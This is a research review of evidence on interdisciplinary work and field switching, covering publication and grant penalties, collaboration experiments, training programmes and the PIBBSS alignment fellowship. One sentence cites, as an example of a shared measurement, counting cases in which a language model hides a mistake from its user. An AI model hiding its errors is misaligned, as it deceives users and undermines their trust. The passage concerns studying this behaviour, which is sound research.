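In *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018), an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher was associated with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations. The 2015 draft, whose figures differ slightly, estimates 24 papers and 297 citations for a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the lower output isn't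 explained only by who chooses such work.

The loss seems to arise mainly before anyone submits a paper. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. This evidence is limited because the journals had accepted all of them. But Leahey and colleagues also followed preprints by the same scientists, and those that reached publication were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that didn't. The 2024 guidelines *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders to embrace interdisciplinarity* cite work by Leahey and colleagues to support the claim that interdisciplinary researchers may wait significantly longer for review, but Leahey and colleagues' data on waiting times show no such delay.

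Working together seems to be slow. In a survey of 68 of the scientists, those whose latest joint paper was more interdisciplinary said communication was less clear and more difficult, though these differences were only marginally significant. The loss of output was smaller among scientists who kept working with the same people. An insider can therefore slow the work as well as contribute knowledge, but the delay probably shrinks as the partners get used to each other. This is a reason to fund partnerships for longer than one project, even though new teams tend to produce more original papers.

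The loss also depended on combining distant subjects within a single paper. Scientists who published in several disciplines but kept each paper within one were more productive than others, possibly because people who write more papers have more chances to publish in different places. If the link is causal, a switcher who writes papers that stay within the new field might avoid the loss from integrating two fields, but would still have to learn the new one. Leahey and colleagues also examined a 2003 national survey of American faculty, in which people working outside the field of their doctorate reported significantly fewer publications than those who had stayed in it.

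### Tenured scholars who studied a second field

Leahey and David McBee interviewed recipients of the Mellon Foundation's New Directions Fellowships, who resemble senior field switchers much more closely. The fellowships give humanities scholars a year to train in another discipline, and the recipients already had tenure. Leahey and McBee approached 34 fellows in English, history and philosophy, and 18 agreed to talk.

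Sixteen of the 18 researchers described the extra mental effort of combining disciplines, 14 said the work took more time, and eight said they had published less as a result. Eleven complained of too little support from colleagues or administrators, but only three complained of too little research money. One historian said that studying a second discipline had kept him from writing an immense number of articles and chapters.

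A philosopher whom Leahey calls Niels asked a potential mentor in his second discipline for help, but the mentor turned him down. He found mathematics too hard to teach himself quickly, and said of the resulting gap in his publications, "It looks like I went into a coma or something." His case fits the idea that people who switch fields need help from insiders, though nobody knows how he would have done with the mentor.

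Other fellows got help from insiders without writing papers with them. One historian kept up with a medical field partly through contacts there. Another asked colleagues for friendly reviews before submitting to journals, since unfamiliar approaches made readers uneasy. Humanities scholars usually work alone, so the fellows may have found switching fields harder than scientists would in a laboratory with many collaborators. Even so, their accounts suggest that much of the difficulty comes from learning the new field.

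### Australian grant proposals

The most comprehensive study of grants, *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, including those that failed. The programme funds basic research in every discipline, from mathematics to the creative arts.

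Applicants had to choose at least one of 1,238 research codes and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. The codes form a tree: phylogeny, the study of evolutionary relationships, is a field within the group "evolutionary biology", which is within the division "biological sciences". Bromham and colleagues treated the codes as species and applied a biodiversity measure that takes account of how distantly related species are and how evenly they are represented. A project that combines biology and art therefore scores higher than one that combines biochemistry and genetics, and an even split between biology and art scores higher than a project that is only 5% art. Scores run from 0, for a single code, to 1.

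The chance of funding fell as the score d rose:

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × d))

This gives a funding rate of 20.5% at an interdisciplinarity score of 0, 17.4% at 0.5 and 14.7% at 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were about 28% less likely to be funded than those in a single field. Adjusting for the type of university barely changed the result.

The chance of funding fell with interdisciplinarity in nearly all fields. This suggests that low success rates in some component fields don't fully explain why interdisciplinary proposals did worse. If they did, proposals based in those fields should have gained by adding a more successful one.

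Bromham and colleagues measured the spread of each project's subject matter, not of its investigators' backgrounds, so a single person could submit a highly interdisciplinary proposal. Each additional investigator was associated with a rise of only about half a percentage point in funding success, and it would take about 13 to offset the difference between an interdisciplinarity score of 0 and a score of 1. The study didn't record which investigators knew which field, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from one well-chosen insider.

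The study also could not show whether the panels were unfair. Bromham and colleagues mention that reviewers may not be equipped to assess every part of a mixed project, but also that such proposals may be less focused or of different average quality. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Gabriele Bammer favours the first explanation, arguing that reviewers from a single discipline may be unable to judge how a project will integrate its parts. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy describe work by Seeber and colleagues that offers some support, since the penalty was smaller where proposals did not go to disciplinary panels. If the way a funder organises its reviewers changes the result, proposal quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

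### Evaluators assigned by chance

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, came closer to comparing how different evaluators judge the same work. They randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a grant competition at a leading research university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They then compared scores by how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own expertise.

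Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own area. Because proposals were assigned at random, this difference must come from the evaluators, not the proposals. It is the opposite of what we would expect if experts favoured work like their own. But it doesn't show whose scores were more accurate, since specialists may notice real flaws that outsiders miss, or may give too much weight to small ones.

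Highly novel proposals also received lower scores. Random assignment is less helpful for explaining this result, because novelty is a feature of the proposal itself. Boudreau and colleagues think the evaluators had trouble assessing unfamiliar ideas, which is plausible, but the novel proposals may also have been worse on average.

Both results matter for a switcher applying for a grant in a new field. The panel will probably consist of insiders, who may be especially strict about the parts of the proposal they know best and sceptical of the parts that are new. An insider co-author could find faults in the familiar parts before the panel does, and might help most with the new parts by explaining why the idea is less strange than it looks.

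These studies concern single decisions, and a scientist who persists may do better over time. Sun and colleagues (2021) found that interdisciplinary researchers in Britain had less impact at first but later won more grants, worth more money. They also held more central positions in networks of collaborators. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) appears to draw on this study. The grant findings are compatible with the Australian result, since people can win more grants by applying more often or by having more partners to apply with, even if each application is less likely to succeed. The long-run results also leave out researchers who left early.

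### Interdisciplinary topics and interdisciplinary references

Journals usually keep rejected manuscripts private, but Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy obtained the decisions on 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals from 2018 to 2022. This study is separate from the one on PhD applicants. They measured how interdisciplinary each manuscript's topic was from its title and abstract, and how interdisciplinary its knowledge base was from its references, using the same formula as Leahey and colleagues for both.

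Manuscripts with topics one standard deviation more interdisciplinary were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while those with references one standard deviation more interdisciplinary were 0.9 points more likely. Both effects are small, given that the journals accepted slightly more than half of the manuscripts in the sample. But the measures relied on a public database of papers, so many manuscripts that never appeared anywhere are missing. If journals often reject the most interdisciplinary papers and their authors then abandon them, the true penalty on topics is larger.

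Xiang and colleagues report that interdisciplinary topics suffered no penalty when the references were also highly interdisciplinary, but by their estimates the penalty disappears only when the references are about 2.3 standard deviations more interdisciplinary than average. At one standard deviation above average, the penalty is still a little more than half its usual size.

Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, were more likely to accept manuscripts that were interdisciplinary in either sense. This suggests that the penalty in other journals depends partly on who is judging. But authors may send their better interdisciplinary work to the interdisciplinary and multi-subject journals.

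Xiang and colleagues suggest that papers for single-discipline journals keep their topic within the journal's discipline while citing widely. An insider could help a switcher choose such a topic, but might also steer them away from questions that no discipline covers.

### Careers in biomedicine

Rejections matter most to people without a permanent job. Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 researchers who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured interdisciplinarity by the share of a paper's references from outside its main discipline, and counted a publishing career as over after five years without a publication.

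Half of the researchers whose early work was in the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by their eighth year. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, from the 10th to the 75th percentile, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than the moderate group, so extreme specialisation seems to carry a risk too.

Their papers' citation counts don't obviously explain the early exits. The more interdisciplinary a paper was, the less likely it was to be among the least cited quarter, even compared with other papers by the same author. About two thirds of this advantage arose because papers that cited nothing outside their main discipline did poorly. Leahey and colleagues had concluded that interdisciplinary scientists produce more flops as well as more hits, but they measured the spread of citations, which extra hits alone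 can increase.

Still, comparing papers by the same author can't show whether the most interdisciplinary scientists were as good as their colleagues. Some who stopped publishing may also have left for jobs outside academia that suited them better. Berkes and colleagues suspect that university departments are part of the cause, because they hire and promote within disciplines. The timing fits, since a researcher who has held a postdoctoral post might be approaching a tenure decision about eight years after the doctorate. If departments are the problem, an insider co-author would be of limited use unless they could also help the researcher find a job.

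Researchers who began as specialists became more interdisciplinary as their careers went on. Berkes and colleagues think an established reputation lets them take on work that is too risky for newcomers. This is encouraging for senior switchers, although former specialists gained slightly less from interdisciplinary papers than researchers who started out interdisciplinary. Going from no outside references to only outside references would lower the risk of a poorly cited paper by 11.1 percentage points for former specialists, compared with 12.5 for the others.

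### What a tenured scientist entering alignment would face

A tenured scientist has already passed the point at which many interdisciplinary careers end. The grant penalty may also be milder in alignment research, where much of the money comes from companies, philanthropies and the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project funds outside researchers. A funder that wants people from other fields may be more receptive to them, much as a journal that wants interdisciplinary papers may be to those papers. But nobody has measured how such funders treat switchers, and if they ask experienced alignment researchers to review proposals, those reviewers may be as strict about proposals in their own subject as the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment. The scientist may also need a national research council to support part of the work, and the grant penalty found in Australia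 may apply there.

Slow recognition would do little harm to a researcher with a secure salary, but a field switcher on a short grant could lose a renewal because of it. A grant of one or two years ends long before the nine years that novel papers needed to show a clear advantage. A domain insider could tell the funder whether the early work is promising, although an insider who is also a co-author has a personal stake in the answer.

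The scientist's home department may be less welcoming than the new funders. According to Information Matters, interdisciplinary papers in fields where they are rare, such as mathematics, need a broader knowledge base to be cited as much as other papers. A mathematician who takes up alignment may therefore get less credit from other mathematicians than a biologist who does the same would get from other biologists. An alignment researcher can do little about that, but a co-author from the mathematician's old field might be able to help.

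Tenure doesn't prevent the loss of time. The Mellon fellows had tenure and a funded year of study, and many still found the work slow. In Leahey and colleagues' data, output fell, if anything, slightly more for older scientists. An insider could save the newcomer time by pointing out what not to read and which problems to avoid, as long as the two don't use up that time trying to understand each other.

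A senior scientist may also bring students and postdoctoral researchers, who don't have tenure, into the new field. They would face the risks that Berkes and colleagues found, even if the senior scientist's own job was safe. An experienced alignment researcher who helped supervise them could vouch for them when they applied for jobs in the field. The senior scientist, as a newcomer, couldn't yet do this with much authority.

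## Experiments and project studies of people brought together across fields

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who chose their own partners, which makes it hard to tell what the partners contributed. Some researchers have avoided this problem by bringing people together at random. Others have compared pairs with people working alone, or followed projects and training programmes that mixed disciplines. None of these studies compared senior field switchers who were assigned an insider with others who were not, but several test something that such a partnership depends on.

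### Ninety minutes in the same room

Switchers first have to find a partner, and *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a short meeting helps. This experiment is separate from the one on grant evaluators. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. A good proposal usually needs both imaging specialists, who know the machines, and clinicians, who know the diseases. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012.

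About 400 researchers took part, and the organisers randomly assigned each of them to one of four rooms. For 90 minutes, the 30 or 40 people in a room took turns standing by a poster of their own idea and walking round to see the others. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the only difference between people who had shared a room and those who hadn't was the chance to meet there.

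Boudreau and colleagues then examined all of the roughly 26,600 pairs of people who had attended on the same night. Of the pairs in different rooms, 0.16% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of those in the same room. This 75% increase is based on only 19 pairs who shared a room and applied together, about 11 of which would probably have done so anyway. Sharing a room therefore produced about eight extra partnerships from some 600 hours of researchers' time, or 75 hours per partnership. In the simplest comparison, the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

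The extra partnerships were nearly all between people working on the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. By the study's counts, about 0.4% of same-area pairs who had been in different rooms applied together, compared with 1.3% of those who had shared a room. (The study's text gives the second figure as 0.94%, which doesn't match the counts.) Among pairs from different clinical areas, the rate was about 0.14% whether or not they had shared a room. Sharing a room helped pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician about as much as it helped other pairs. So a difference in methods may hinder a new partnership less than a difference in subject, though eleven same-area pairs are weak evidence.

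Most applicants didn't look for strangers to work with. Two thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended the events. Having written a paper together raised the chance of a joint application about a hundred times as much as sharing a room did. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who hadn't, so the meetings changed who worked together but showed no sign of improving the proposals.

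### What the meetings led to

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, looked beyond grant applications and followed the same researchers' publications from 2013 to 2018. At the events, 306 of the researchers had worn electronic badges that recorded who stood face to face with whom for at least a minute.

People choose whom to talk to, so a simple comparison between pairs who talked and pairs who didn't would be misleading. Lane and colleagues therefore used the random assignment to rooms. Sharing a room made two people about 13 percentage points more likely to talk. If sharing a room mattered only through those extra conversations, the effect of a conversation is the effect of sharing a room divided by 0.13, or roughly eight times as large. This method removes the selection bias but magnifies any random error by the same factor.

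Overall, sharing a room did not change how many papers a pair went on to write together. The estimates differed according to how much the two people's clinical areas overlapped:

| Overlap in clinical area | Share of pairs | Effect of talking on joint papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | Close to zero | – |
| Partial | 1.9% | 1.17 more | 0.21 fewer to 2.56 more |
| Complete | 12.6% | 0.98 fewer | 0.24 to 1.73 fewer |

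This result is weak support for Lane and colleagues' conclusion that encounters work best between people who share some but not all of their interests, though the conclusion may well be true. The interval for partial overlap includes zero. A pair could overlap partially only if at least one member had proposed an idea spanning two clinical areas, and only about 4% of proposals did. The partial-overlap group therefore depends on around 13 scientists, and one or two productive friendships could account for much of the gain.

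The loss of joint papers among people in the same area is also hard to take literally. The average pair wrote 0.03 papers together, so most had none to lose. The same method also implies that people in the same area who talked later cited each other minus 2.2 times, which is impossible.

A second measure gives better evidence. Librarians and computer programs tag biomedical papers with standard keywords, and Lane and colleagues measured what share of a pair's later keywords one person had apparently picked up from the other. They divided the pairs into three roughly equal groups by how many keywords their earlier papers had in common. In the middle group, with 3 to 11 in common, talking raised the share from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new keywords per scientist. It had no clear effect on pairs with fewer or more in common.

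If this applies to field switchers, a complete outsider may gain little from a first meeting with an insider. The outsider might do better to read for a few months first, or to start with someone whose work lies between the two fields. But a year on a joint project gives two people much more time to build common ground than a 90-minute conversation does.

### How partners come to understand each other

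The historian Peter Galison argued in *Image and Logic* (1997), his history of the instruments of particle physics, that scientists from different traditions can work together in what he called a *trading zone*. Two peoples can trade fish for baskets without agreeing on what either is for, as long as they agree on the terms of the exchange. Galison argued that scientists similarly develop a simplified shared language, like the pidgins that traders speak, which covers only what they need to do together. Physicists and engineers built radar this way in the United States during the Second World War. The physicists learned to express their theory of electromagnetic fields as simple circuits that engineers could calculate with, so the engineers didn't have to learn the theory.

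A switcher and an insider could start by agreeing on what to measure. For example, an alignment researcher and a psychologist may disagree about whether a language model can have goals, but they can still agree on how to count the cases in which a model hides a mistake from its user, and run the experiment.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it as its members do. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but had never done such research himself. When he and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions, other gravitational-wave physicists failed to tell which answers were his.

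Collins and Evans think that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists at length, and that reading alone is not enough. If they are right, insiders offer something that reading can't. But a pair may need only one person with this expertise. The switcher can learn the insider's language while still contributing methods from the old field, or the insider can learn the switcher's.

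Both accounts come from case histories, so they show how a partnership can work but not how often it does. They also suggest different timescales, since a pair may need only weeks to agree on a shared measurement, while Collins needed years to become fluent.

### Pairs, lone workers and AI

The Harvard experiment compared different pairs with one another. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a pair does better than one person, for which Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker, let researchers assign its staff at random.

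Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day online developing ideas for their own parts of the business, such as new products or packaging. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Half of each group had the help of an AI model. Experts who didn't know who had produced which proposal scored them from 1 to 10. Dell'Acqua and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations of the scores of people who worked alone without AI:

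| | Average gain in quality | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Pairing raised scores, and because chance decided who had a partner, talented people choosing each other can't explain the gain. But a pair uses two people's time. If two people had worked separately and the company had kept the better proposal, its score would have been about 0.56 standard deviations above average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. That is more than twice the gain from pairing. The advantage of separate work would be smaller in practice, because some of the variation in scores reflects disagreement between judges and the company might not recognise the better proposal. Still, a funder deciding whether to pair a switcher with an insider should also consider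 what the two would produce separately.

Some employees rarely developed products, so they were new to the task, though not to the business. Without AI, pairs in which neither person had experience did no better than inexperienced people working alone, while pairs with at least one experienced member scored 0.31 higher than experienced people alone. These results suggest that including an insider helps, but the difference between the two gains from pairing could be due to chance. Inexperienced people working alone scored almost exactly as well as experienced ones, so the task evidently required little that newcomers lacked, whereas scientists who enter an unfamiliar field usually lack much of what they need.

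AI replaced some of what a partner contributed. Researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Giving AI to a lone worker raised quality by 0.37, while giving it to a pair added only 0.15 to the quality achieved by pairing alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 40% of the lone worker's gain came from help that anyone could use and 60% from AI filling the role of a partner. They call this split indicative, and it is very uncertain because the 0.15 could be due to chance.

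Human partners still seemed useful for choosing among ideas and for producing top proposals. Each person or pair produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for those with AI. This is consistent with partners helping to filter ideas, although participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose. Pairs with AI were also about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a proposal in the top 10%, though this difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

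The participants used GPT-4 and, in July, GPT-4o. Newer models are much more capable, so the experiment probably understates how much AI can now help someone who works alone. A switcher can ask a model to explain a field's notation, find earlier work or check a design, all of which once took up an insider's time. Models may not be able to replace the knowledge that insiders have never written down. A model may also help a switcher finish a project without learning much. Many participants submitted proposals in which AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences.

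### Contests that outsiders win

Outsiders can also work without a partner if insiders tell them exactly what to solve. InnoCentive, a company that started inside the drug maker Eli Lilly, ran prize contests for problems that firms' own laboratories had mostly failed to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these contests, whose prizes averaged about $30,000. In one widely told example, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying electromagnetism.

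Contest records include failed attempts, which publication records leave out. Of 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 won at least one prize, and the firms judged 49 of the problems solved. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked all 993 how far the problem lay from their own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), and received 320 usable replies. People further from the problem were more likely to win, with each step on the scale raising the chance by 3.3%. This apparently means percentage points, which would be a large effect when 6% of the 993 won. The result is fairly fragile, because leaving out solvers who had worked in teams raised the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance from about 5% to 11%.

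The winners seem to have used what they already knew. Almost three quarters based their solutions at least partly on earlier ones, their own or other people's. Solvers with fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win, so the successful outsider was often a specialist from another field. This pattern resembles the knowledge expeditions that Shi and Evans found to be highly cited. Few winners worked in teams, and more than 80% of all winners had consulted nobody outside their own team.

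The contests still needed insiders. Before each one, the firm's scientists picked the problem, specified what would count as a solution, and worked with InnoCentive's staff to describe the problem in two or three pages that scientists from other fields could follow. Afterwards they judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. The contest is therefore a form of pairing in which insiders define the problem and judge the solutions, outsiders work on solving it, and the two never meet.

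The firms' scientists had also usually tried the problem already. Problems that a typical insider could solve were therefore unlikely to reach the contest, which gave people with different ideas an advantage. The same outsiders might have done badly on the laboratory's ordinary work. Solvers also chose which problems to attempt, and someone far from a field would have little reason to enter unless they had spotted a connection. Finally, solvers rated their own distance from the problem, in most cases probably after learning whether they had won.

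This arrangement saves insiders' time but takes up a lot of outsiders' time. On average, about ten people submitted a solution to each problem. Winners reported spending about 112 hours and the rest about 33, which comes to roughly 1,200 hours of outsiders' work for every problem solved, not counting the time of people who gave up. That could be worthwhile for a field with few insiders and many interested outsiders, and alignment researchers have also tried writing down problems for newcomers. But Jeppesen and Lakhani's findings apply to problems with clear tests of success, such as whether an enzyme stays stable at a high pH. Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as a solution, so outsiders may need to talk to them to find out what they want.

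### Different disciplines and different places

A joint project takes much longer than a day, so the difficulties of working together have time to build up. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied these difficulties in projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded. Working across disciplines is different from working across physical distance, though the two are easy to confuse. A physicist and a biologist in the same building can meet every day, but two biologists in different cities can't.

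*Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003), an early version of the pair's first study, found that having investigators at different universities caused more trouble than having them in different disciplines. Projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results. Bringing the researchers together in person reduced these problems somewhat. The published version from 2005, which appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covers 62 projects.

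*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study of 491 projects, found that projects did better when investigators clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Projects involving several universities again did worse than those at a single university.

In his talk *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings (2010) listed findings that people who work apart talk informally less, share less background, know less about what the others are doing and misunderstand one another more. He distinguished these problems from differences between institutions, such as which journals they value and whether they promote people for interdisciplinary work. Moving a switcher into the insider's office would solve many of the problems caused by distance but not those caused by institutional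 differences.

These studies have clear limits. The project leaders reported their own results in questionnaires, according to the lecture slides *Collaboration on the Web* (Stanford HCI, 2009), and leaders of mixed projects may count the mixing itself as a success. The finding that involving several disciplines did little harm is compatible with Leahey and colleagues' evidence that interdisciplinary scientists publish fewer papers, because a project can train students and build useful tools while producing papers slowly. Most of the investigators presumably stayed in their own fields.

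A natural experiment provides better evidence about place. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes a study of chemists by Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and a co-author. When travel became cheaper, projects that combined knowledge and skills from different subfields became more common, as did novel and higher-quality projects. Good scientists surrounded by weaker colleagues benefited most. Distance had evidently prevented some useful partnerships across fields, and a fairly ordinary saving was enough to start them. Funding regular visits might therefore be worthwhile for a senior scientist who can't move to one of the few cities where alignment researchers are concentrated.

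### Two mentors for physicists entering biology

Some funders have built pairing into their training programmes. In the 1990s, biology was producing far more data than biologists were used to analysing, so the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private American foundation, paid for ten programmes to bring physicists, mathematicians, chemists, computer scientists and engineers into the field. *Early Career Outcomes*, by Sung, Sankaran and colleagues, describes how the programmes worked and what became of the participants.

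The fund required each programme to have one director from biology and one from the physical or mathematical sciences, and strongly encouraged programmes to give participants two mentors. The money wasn't tied to a single department, so a participant could belong to more than one research group. Participants also had to present their work to mixed audiences. The fund left the other details to the universities and asked them to find their own ways to overcome the barriers of language and culture between the fields.

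In 2007 and 2008, Sung and colleagues asked 367 former participants for their CVs, and 60% replied. Of those who replied, 152 had completed a doctorate, most of them in a physical or mathematical subject. By 2007, 92 had found permanent jobs, 75 of them in academia. Sixty of those 75 had tenured or tenure-track posts, and 34 had a role on at least one grant from the National Institutes of Health. Most of the people with such grants had stayed in their original disciplines, working in departments outside biology, such as physics or statistics.

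Most also continued to work across fields. Sung and colleagues had a biologist classify the last five papers of 70 of the academics, and 54 of them had at least three that were interdisciplinary. But the biologist judged the papers by their titles and journals and counted everything in certain journals as interdisciplinary.

The fund's headline figure, that 80% of the academics had tenure-track posts, excludes everyone who had gone elsewhere or was still in training. People in tenure-track posts made up 65% of those with any permanent job and 39% of all 152. People whose careers had gone badly were probably also less likely to send in a CV.

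The results are evidence against a common fear when the programmes began, that people trained between fields would be unable to get academic jobs or grants. They don't show that the programmes helped. The fund had picked strong institutions, including Princeton and the California Institute of Technology, whose students tend to do well anyway. Sung and colleagues had no comparison group and describe their figures as a baseline. Most of them had also worked for the fund. The participants were students and postdoctoral researchers with time to retrain, unlike a professor with a laboratory to run.

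IGERT, an American graduate training scheme, made pairing more formal. Its *Faculty-fellow collaborations benefit all* describes a programme in which each student had a main professor and a second one from another discipline. At the end of the first year, the student wrote a research proposal, which anonymous reviewers from both disciplines assessed and both professors had to approve. Students typically had to strengthen the section on the second discipline before approval. They also spent ten weeks in the second professor's laboratory. The programme credits this arrangement with joint grants and publications but gives no figures.

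The required proposal gives both mentors a reason to engage with the same work, which a second mentor who only advises occasionally may never do. Burroughs Wellcome encouraged dual mentoring without requiring it, so it could have learned something from its own records about how much a second mentor matters. Sung and colleagues did not compare participants with two mentors to those with one.

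## Fellowships that pair newcomers with alignment researchers

Among alignment training programmes, the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) comes closest to pairing field switchers with insiders. Since 2022 it has brought in researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy for three months at a time, usually to work on a project with a mentor who already does alignment research. The organisers believe that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, animals and societies know things that could help make AI systems safe.

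Nearly all the evidence about the fellowship comes from its organisers, who depend on funders to continue it. They had no comparison group, and most of their results are their own judgements or answers to satisfaction surveys. They also reported failures, which are often more useful than the successes for working out what a mentor can and can't do.

### How the fellowship works

Applicants don't need to arrive with a project. PIBBSS discusses their interests over several rounds of interviews, develops a proposal with them and finds them a mentor along the way. Mentors also influence the choice of topics. According to PIBBSS's review of the 2022 fellowship, two organisers asked mentors what they wanted from other fields and sorted the answers into six research areas, including evolutionary selection and social and economic coordination.

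The 2022 fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the summer began. They then worked on their projects, attended retreats and talks, and had weekly check-ins. In 2023 the organisers added three written reports, due at the start, middle and end. According to *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's account of the 2023 fellowship, fellows had to explain in these reports their goal and plan, how the work might reduce the risks from AI, how it might fail, and what progress they had made. They think the reports led to more and better written work. Organising all this for 18 fellows took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, on top of the mentors' time.

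The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* gives the example of Aron Vallinder, a 2024 fellow who worked with a mentor, Edward Hughes, on cultural evolution among AI agents. They studied when groups of agents develop stable norms of cooperation while playing economic games. This was a fairly small shift for Vallinder, since PIBBSS describes the project in its 2024 review as in line with the existing direction of Vallinder's research.

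The first three summers differed in size and in how much time the fellows spent together:

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Time together in person | Mentors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Two retreats, with an optional office in Prague | 8 of 10 thought it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Two retreats and six weeks in Prague | Favourable, but without figures |
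| 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | Three months in London | 6 of 8 rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or above |

### Successes and failures in 2022

PIBBSS chose 20 people from 121 applicants for its first fellowship. Six of them had hardly come across AI risk before, and only four had any technical background in it. The organisers judged that between 6 and 10 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research, and that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12. They also counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors, so most of the pairs apparently didn't last beyond the summer.

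Mentors said they benefited mainly from developing their own ideas with someone who saw the problem differently, and from meeting people they might work with later. Ten of the 14 mentors answered the survey, and six of those ten called mentoring a strictly better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

The organisers thought their biggest failure was that fellows produced too little that other people could read. They partly blamed the fellows' academic careers. Fellows often aimed for something like a journal article instead of posting early results on a forum, where alignment researchers could have criticised the work within days. Other commitments also took time away from some projects. A professor with students and a laboratory would probably face the same conflict more sharply.

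A reader of the review asked why it didn't link to the fellows' research. An organiser replied that some fellows had submitted papers or were still working, and that a few projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's research and might never lead to a publication. A switcher can help an insider in ways that don't appear in publication records.

The projects closest to current AI systems had the most trouble. About half of the 18 projects dealt with general questions about agents, complex systems or minds. Philosophers and complexity scientists already have words for these subjects, so they could talk to alignment researchers fairly easily. Roughly half of these general projects gained momentum. Five others tried to use ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology or statistical mechanics to explain how modern AI systems learn or what they compute. Their results varied more, and mentors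 were less excited about them. A fellow applying evolutionary theory to a neural network first had to work out which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training, and nobody had done this in enough detail.

The projects of this kind that did well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning, so a summer with an insider didn't seem to make up for a lack of basic technical knowledge. Five projects are too few to be sure, but the result fits the Harvard experiment, in which people who already shared some knowledge learned the most from talking to each other. PIBBSS therefore planned to teach more machine learning and to give more weight to prior experience with it when choosing fellows for such projects.

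PIBBSS also attracted few legal and political theorists. Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, which is one reason the organisers later looked for more experienced people. The organisers suspected that much of the fellowship's value might come from occasionally persuading a senior or highly promising scholar to work on alignment.

### Fellows who worked without a mentor

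In 2023 PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two, which left a handful of fellows without a mentor. The organisers allowed a fellow to go without one only when they were excited about the proposed research and had good evidence that the fellow could work independently. Nora and Dusan concluded that the arrangement "essentially worked well" and could help with the shortage of mentors.

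This is the closest alignment has to a comparison between pairing and working alone, but it can't show that mentors are unnecessary. The organisers picked fellows they expected to manage without a mentor, so these fellows might have done well under any arrangement, and perhaps even better with a mentor. They also weren't entirely alone, since they had the same retreats, project reports and office as everyone else, and could ask other people's mentors for advice in Prague.

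A fairer test would assign the available mentors by lottery among all the fellows who met the high bar. But it would be hard to find enough people. Suppose 80% of fellows with a mentor would do well, compared with 50% of those without one. A trial would then need about 39 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of 78 is slightly more than PIBBSS had trained by early 2026.

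Some fellows who had mentors seem to have needed little from them. One mentor was delighted with a project that had taken "very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another said that in meetings the fellow mostly reported the past week's findings, while the mentor offered encouragement, resources and contacts. This mentor had been excited in general terms about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The fellow came up with several possible projects in that area, chose one and carried it out.

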